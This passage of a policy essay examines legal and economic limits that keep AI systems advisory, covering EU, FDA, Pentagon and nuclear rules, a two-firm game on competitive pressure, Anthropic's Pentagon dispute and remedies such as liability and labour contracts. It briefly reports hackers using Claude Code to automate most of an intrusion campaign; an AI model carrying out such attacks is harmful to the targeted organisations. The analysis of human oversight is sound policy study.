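That fund could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper with an override button on the screen and a warning about automation bias in the manual. But knowing about a bias doesn't reliably prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed. The doctor may also be rushing because her manager gives her 600 cases a day, and a better screen wouldn't help much with that. A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary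 competence, training, authority and support. To prove a breach, a regulator would need the doctor's caseload, her instructions and evidence of what happened to colleagues who overrode the AI.

### An easier route to market for advice

In the United States, a company can sell some medical software more easily if it advises a professional than if it acts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's current interpretation of the law is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

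To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines, and support or give recommendations to a health professional. The last criterion, and the most important for advisory limits, is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and that the software show the professional any relevant information that is missing for her patient.

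The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. It is willing not to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. According to the National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe decisions in many healthcare settings, so developers still face some uncertainty.

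The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient than its 2022 interpretation about software that offers a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' objections to the earlier version. The agency still holds that a specific directive goes beyond support, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The older preference for lists rests on the assumption that a list leaves a doctor more room to think. The evidence for this is weak, since radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed a wrong first suggestion more often when it came at the top of a list.

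Under these criteria, a system that recommended a lisinopril renewal to a doctor and showed her its reasons could probably avoid device regulation. If it sent the prescription straight to the pharmacy, it would lose the exemption because it would no longer be supporting a professional's decision. Software that advises patients is also a device, even if the patient makes the final choice.

The FDA's rules probably don't cover the hip patient's insurer, because its software helps decide what to pay for, not how to diagnose or treat her. If a hospital doctor accepted an AI's treatment recommendation in six seconds, the developer could still qualify for the exemption, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. The FDA would need evidence about the product, such as its labelling, its marketing and tests of whether doctors could follow its reasoning. A brochure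 promising "one-click treatment decisions" might be more useful evidence than a record of one doctor accepting a recommendation quickly.

A developer whose software qualifies as advisory can sell it without showing the FDA how often it is wrong. A system that acts on its own may face much more testing before it reaches patients, so the advisory product isn't necessarily safer.

### Decisions to use force

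The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It does not require a human to approve every lethal strike, though people often describe American policy that way. For a particular weapon, the department can decide that the appropriate judgment is a commander's choice to switch it on in a certain area for a certain time.

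The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, according to the definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target before launch.

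Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming weapons are also exempt. Those defensive systems may face attacks too fast or too large for a person to approve each shot. The directive lets them act autonomously for much the same reason that engineers let Auto GCAS take over a fighter jet.

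An officer might approve an AI's proposed target in six seconds. If the weapon then attacks only that target, it still fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive sets no minimum time for selecting a target. But the officer must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, so approving the target that quickly could still be a breach. Investigators would need to establish what she saw, what other evidence she could have checked and how many targets she had to handle.

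The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover the software that proposed the target. A targeting program such as Maven could therefore influence thousands of strikes without the review that a single new autonomous drone would need. SCHUFA takes the opposite approach, under which strong influence over a decision can be enough to bring an adviser within the law.

These definitions remain in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated rather than replaced. Congress has also considered putting rules on human control into law. A provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill is meant to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate panel has approved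 rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval alone doesn't make them law.

In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement contains no penalty. It concerns how people carry out the decision much more than how the president reaches it, so AI could still analyse the warning data or rank the options. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

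### Enforcement and proof

The rules also differ in how much a breach could cost and who would pursue it:

| Rule | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | State health plan and insurance regulators | Health plans: a fine for each failure, with the amount left to the regulator | In force |
| Illinois therapy act | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force |
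| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities and courts | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly national market regulators | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA criteria | FDA | Warnings, seizures or court orders if a company sells an unauthorised device | Law in force; guidance not binding |
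| Directive 3000.09 | The department itself | None specific to the directive | Issued in January 2023 |
| Nuclear policy statement | Nobody in particular | None | Enacted in December 2024 |

California can do more than fine health plans that break SB 1120. A plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime, according to a digest of the bill by the California Legislature (2025). The state's Department of Managed Health Care can also audit how often plans refuse care, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

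Article 22 has been enforced. Besides the SCHUFA and Uber judgments, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine in 2025 against a financial company that had rejected credit card applications automatically and then failed to explain the rejections properly. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can have broken it. The California and Illinois statutes give regulators powers, but their texts don't show whether regulators use them. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, before California passed SB 1120, so their lawsuit doesn't directly test that law.

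A patient can rarely prove on her own that nobody considered her case. The refusal letter includes a doctor's name but doesn't show that the doctor spent six seconds on her case. In California, the letter to the patient's own doctor must include a direct telephone number for the professional responsible for the decision, so her doctor can at least call and ask what that person read. Under the GDPR, a patient can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but this wouldn't reveal whether the insurer's doctor opened the file.

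A regulator can demand better evidence, most usefully computer logs of which documents the doctor opened and for how long, together with a copy of what the AI showed her. The regulator would need the logs to check any claim that she had read the record earlier, and the copy to judge whether a short look was enough. Independent doctors could then re-examine a sample of refusals to estimate how many patients the insurer had wrongly refused, although a medically correct refusal can still break a rule that requires a person to review it.

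These records could also affect whether fines deter hurried refusals. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, which costs $25 at $150 an hour. If a regulator detects only one hurried refusal in 1,000, the fine for each one detected would have to exceed $25,000 before careful review became the cheaper choice. If the regulator could use logs to find every hurried refusal, a fine of just over $25 would be enough.

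## Can an advisory limit survive competition?

A firm that keeps its AI in an advisory role has to pay people to act on the advice. If a rival does without those people and charges less, the first firm may have to copy it or lose customers, even if both firms favor the limit. Even without competition, users of coding agents loosen their own limits as they gain experience.

### Why agents might win

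The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky pointed out that most software can either display the best action it calculates or carry it out. Branwen accepts that people could build AI that only displays its answers, but he expects them to prefer AI that acts.

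His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to draw up a financial plan and an adviser takes ten minutes to check it. If a new model works ten times faster, the total falls from 20 minutes to 11. Without the adviser, the plan would take one minute. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay and cost.

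Branwen adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players added value by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

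Like Chai and Railton, he also argues that AI systems learn more if they can act. A system that chooses which examples to study, or how long to work on a problem, can learn more from the same data than one that takes whatever it receives. And an agent can choose to only give advice, so in principle it can do anything an adviser can.

The argument about learning is weaker against advisory limits than the economic one, because a developer can let a model choose its own training examples without giving it any way to send a payment. The claim that an agent can always hold back also assumes that the agent knows when it should, and a cautious buyer doubts that.

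The economic argument depends on the task. A trading firm that waits ten minutes for approval loses the trade, but a client whose tax is due in ten days won't notice the delay. If a tax firm has too many plans to check, it can hire more advisers, so the main cost of checking is their wages. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $25, which matters a lot if the plan sells for $40 and very little if it sells for $2,000.

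### What else buyers pay for

Buyers also want a system that works, someone to hold responsible when it doesn't, and insurance against the loss. Branwen's own example of high-speed trading illustrates this. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Because it traded faster than any human supervisor could, it lost about $440 million in just 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

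Trading firms did not go back to having people approve each order. American rules require automatic checks that block orders above preset limits, and the market regulator fined Knight $12 million for inadequate checks. Competition had eliminated human approval in this industry, but it did not prevent other limits on what the software could do.

Insurance could encourage firms to limit AI to advice, because an insurer can charge more to cover an agent that moves money than one that only drafts payments. If letting the agent act adds a 1 percent annual chance of a $50 million loss, full cover should cost at least $500,000 more a year. A firm that would save only $300,000 a year by dropping its reviewers would then keep them. But insurers need data to set such prices, and some have preferred not to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers,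 introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A firm whose policy excludes all such harm gets no lower premium for limiting its AI to advice.

Restraint can also attract employees and customers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must also stay near the front of the field for its example to influence others, which encourages rivals to race on capability as well as safety.

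Many products have remained tools despite decades of competition. For example, no program that decides on a budget and spends it has driven spreadsheets off the market. But *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Branwen concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the spread of agents, but he claims that "the pressure will always be there".

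### A game between two firms

A simple game shows how this pressure can produce a result that neither firm wants. The numbers are invented, and stand for each firm's yearly profit. Two firms sell the same financial planning service, and each either restricts its AI to advice or lets it act. Firm A's profit comes first in each cell:

| | B restricts | B lets its AI act |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
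| **A lets its AI act** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one of two competing firms lets its AI act, that firm cuts its prices and takes customers from the other. If both do, neither gains customers, and both charge less and pay for more mistakes.

The two firms face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If Firm B restricts its AI, Firm A earns 4 by letting its own AI act and 3 by restricting it. If B lets its AI act, A earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by restricting. A therefore earns 1 more by letting its AI act, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms let their AIs act and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had restricted them.

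A fine can change the outcome by making it unprofitable to break a rule against acting. If the fine is *F* and inspectors detect a breach with probability *q*, the expected fine is *q* × *F*. Acting gains a firm 1, so it becomes unprofitable when *q* × *F* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of breaches, the fine must exceed 4. If they catch 5 percent, it must exceed 20, which is more than six years of profit under mutual restraint. Many firms would go bankrupt before paying that much, which is another reason to improve detection with logs and signed approvals.

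Firms that compete year after year may not need the threat of a fine to keep their AI advisory. Suppose each of two firms restricts its AI to advice until the other lets its AI act, and then permanently lets its own act too. The firm that abandons the limit first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If the chance of the competition continuing for another year is always above one half, the expected loss exceeds the gain. But each firm must be able to see whether the other is restricting its AI. The reasoning also fails if a firm believes that a short lead would win the whole market, because it would then expect no later years of competition.

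The dilemma disappears if both firms do better when both AIs act than when both only advise. Suppose the AI improves and the payoffs in the bottom right cell become 3.5 each. Each firm still does better by letting its AI act, whatever the other does, but now both end up above 3. A fine that kept them at 3 would cost each firm 0.5 a year.

The firms behave the same in both versions, so a regulator who sees companies rushing to remove human approval can't conclude from this alone that the rush is harmful. She first needs evidence of harm, such as error rates and how many mistakes reviewers catch. She also has to consider the effects on people who aren't in the table. Both firms could earn 3.5 while their clients lost more to wrong payments than the firms gained. Clients could also lose if the firms agreed to keep expensive reviewers who caught almost nothing, and the firms passed the cost on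 to them.

### The Pentagon and its other vendors

In 2026 the American government used its buying power to remove a limit on how it could use Anthropic's Claude. Its defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous warfare resembles an advisory limit, because Claude could still analyse intelligence while people decided whether to attack. The surveillance ban restricts what Claude is used for, whoever makes the decisions. Anthropic also argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, so it did not present that limit as holding back a fully capable system.

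In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

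Anthropic sued in two courts because the government relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and acted without a reasoned basis. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

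On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the ruling stands unless the court grants it. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

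Commentators on the dispute disagree about who should control a critical technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. By contrast, CCIA, an industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

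In the two-firm game, a firm loses business to its rival if it is the only one to restrict its AI. In Anthropic's case, the buyer, the Pentagon, also imposed a penalty. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a complete victory in court would remove only the penalty. The California judge noted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so it can still buy from a company with fewer conditions.

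The limit was also hard to enforce. The California court found that it was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the department used the model. The company might therefore never have learned of a breach.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic also loosened a limit on itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, it promised to pause the development of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Although a pause in development isn't an advisory limit, either one puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow.

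The company's reasoning was similar to the logic of the game. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

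This argument could well be right, but every company in the race can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops. It also favours what is profitable for the company making it. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about what would make the world safer or found the promise too expensive to keep. Either way, breaking the promise carried no penalty apart from embarrassment, and Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary.

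Competition has not ended unilateral restraint altogether. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing this, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Holding back a finished model costs a company sales but lets it continue its research and keep its technical lead. That is probably easier to sustain than halting development, though the pause was only days old in early December and nobody knew how long it would last.

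### One pilot in the cockpit

Airlines have a strong financial reason to reduce their crews. Large airliners need two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Manufacturers including Airbus and Dassault have worked on cockpits that would let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other slept. The autopilot already does most of the flying then, so the change would mainly reduce the number of people supervising it.

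A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in the cruise was as safe as flying with two. A pilot alone might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing. The resting pilot might be groggy when woken for an emergency, and no one would be there to catch the flying pilot's mistakes. The controls would also be unattended whenever the flying pilot went to the toilet. Flying the entire journey with one pilot would be even harder to justify.

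The limit has survived so far because it applies to every airline. A carrier that wanted to save on pilots couldn't do so secretly, because regulators approve aircraft and crew requirements, and airlines keep records of who flew. In the game's terms, *q* is close to 1. Foreign airlines can't easily avoid the limit either, because a country can refuse to let their aircraft land.

But airliner crews have shrunk before, as better equipment replaced navigators, radio operators and flight engineers. When pilots' unions objected to jets without a flight engineer, an American presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots were enough. Two-pilot jets became standard and flying kept getting safer, for many reasons, so the warnings about losing the third crew member were a poor guide. The European study leaves open the possibility that a future cockpit will pass the test that current ones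 failed.

### Opponents who ignore the rules

In cyber defence, the rivals are criminals and foreign governments, and fines or agreements are unlikely to restrain them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. The hackers kept something like an approval role, but only where they found it useful.

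Suppose an attacker's agent needs ten minutes to copy a company's customer files, and the company's own agent detects it after two. If an analyst then takes 15 minutes to approve a response, the files will already have been copied, however good the agent's advice was. Competition is therefore a much better argument for autonomous action here than in financial planning, where a firm that keeps its AI advisory loses only some customers.

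The defender still doesn't need to let its agent do everything. It could let the agent disconnect a laptop but require a person's approval before it deletes a server, just as the bank lets an agent freeze a card but not close an account. If the agent could delete servers without approval, an attacker could do great damage just by triggering false alarms. Fast defensive measures can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments.

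### Remedies and whom they bind

A remedy for the two-firm dilemma has to reach the rivals that matter and reveal when one of them breaks the limit:

| Remedy | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Common legal minimum | Every firm in the jurisdiction | Inspections, licences and logs |
| Liability and insurance | Any firm a victim can sue | A victim traces the harm, or an insurer checks |
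| Procurement terms | Firms that sell to that buyer | The buyer inspects what it uses |
| Labour contracts | Employers covered by the contract | Workers see it happen |
| Industry agreements | Companies that join | Members' reports, or audits they accept |
| Assessors inside laboratories | Laboratories that admit them | Assessors talk to staff and read records |
| Agreements between states | Governments that join | Intelligence, or inspections if the agreement allows them |

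A legal minimum fits the game best, because it applies to both firms and penalizes violations. It is weakest for services that can be provided from abroad, such as software. Amodei now calls for American legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. These mainly concern how companies build models, so a law could include all five and still let a bank decide which payments its agent makes without human approval.

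Liability applies to more firms than any list of rules, since a victim can sue over a harm that no legislator foresaw. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion takes a risk that could do $10 billion of damage, it would pay for at most a tenth of that damage. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own". Liability can also push firms to let an AI act instead of only advising. If an AI became clearly safer than the people checking it, a patient harmed when a reviewer wrongly overrode it might sue the hospital for keeping the reviewer.

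Buyers can impose limits. A public health service could refuse to buy any system that sends prescriptions without a doctor's approval, and every company that wanted the contract would have to comply. Such terms work better when the buyer wants the limit than when the seller does, because the health service can inspect its own computers, whereas Anthropic could not inspect the Pentagon's. But a buyer that wants fewer limits can use the same power, as Hegseth did.

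Breaches of labour contracts are easier to detect. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human interaction. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes, but with staffing guarantees. A dockworker can see whether a crane has an operator and report it to her union the same day, and the union can file a grievance or threaten another strike.

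The clause also has limits. It protects jobs, so it could require a worker to stand beside a machine she has no real power to control. It doesn't cover West Coast ports, some of which already have automated terminals, and shippers can send some of their cargo there. Most office workers whose employers use AI agents have no union to negotiate such a clause.

Companies can reach agreements faster than legislatures can pass laws. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the framework binding, according to *Super Intelligence,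 Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

Agreements among competitors can also be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement not to compete by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegation is so far unproven, and public statements of similar opinions are not obviously an agreement.

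The legal worry is still serious. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger the public. An agreement between two firms to keep human reviewers could face the same objection, since it might raise prices. Rivals can, however, legally lobby together for a law that requires reviewers. This is slower, but lawmakers, rather than the firms, would decide whether the limit is worth its cost.

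Assessors inside laboratories can see things that no customer or inspector would. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Such assessors could check whether a laboratory's own agents start training runs or change security settings without a person's approval. They are less useful for finding out what thousands of customers allow their agents to do. They also can't impose fines, and in the game even perfect detection changes nothing if there is no penalty. Bad publicity may serve as a penalty if customers or regulators react to it.

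No higher authority can collect fines from states. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections or penalties. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a launch requires an officer's consent.

Such a statement may hold anyway if the two countries aren't in a dilemma. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would risk an accidental war and give up personal control over their use. If both leaders would keep a person in charge whatever the other did, each only needs reassurance that the other sees it the same way. That could change if one side came to fear an attack too fast for a person to answer. The two governments have since taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei, which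 might help if a false alarm made one suspect the other of letting a machine decide.
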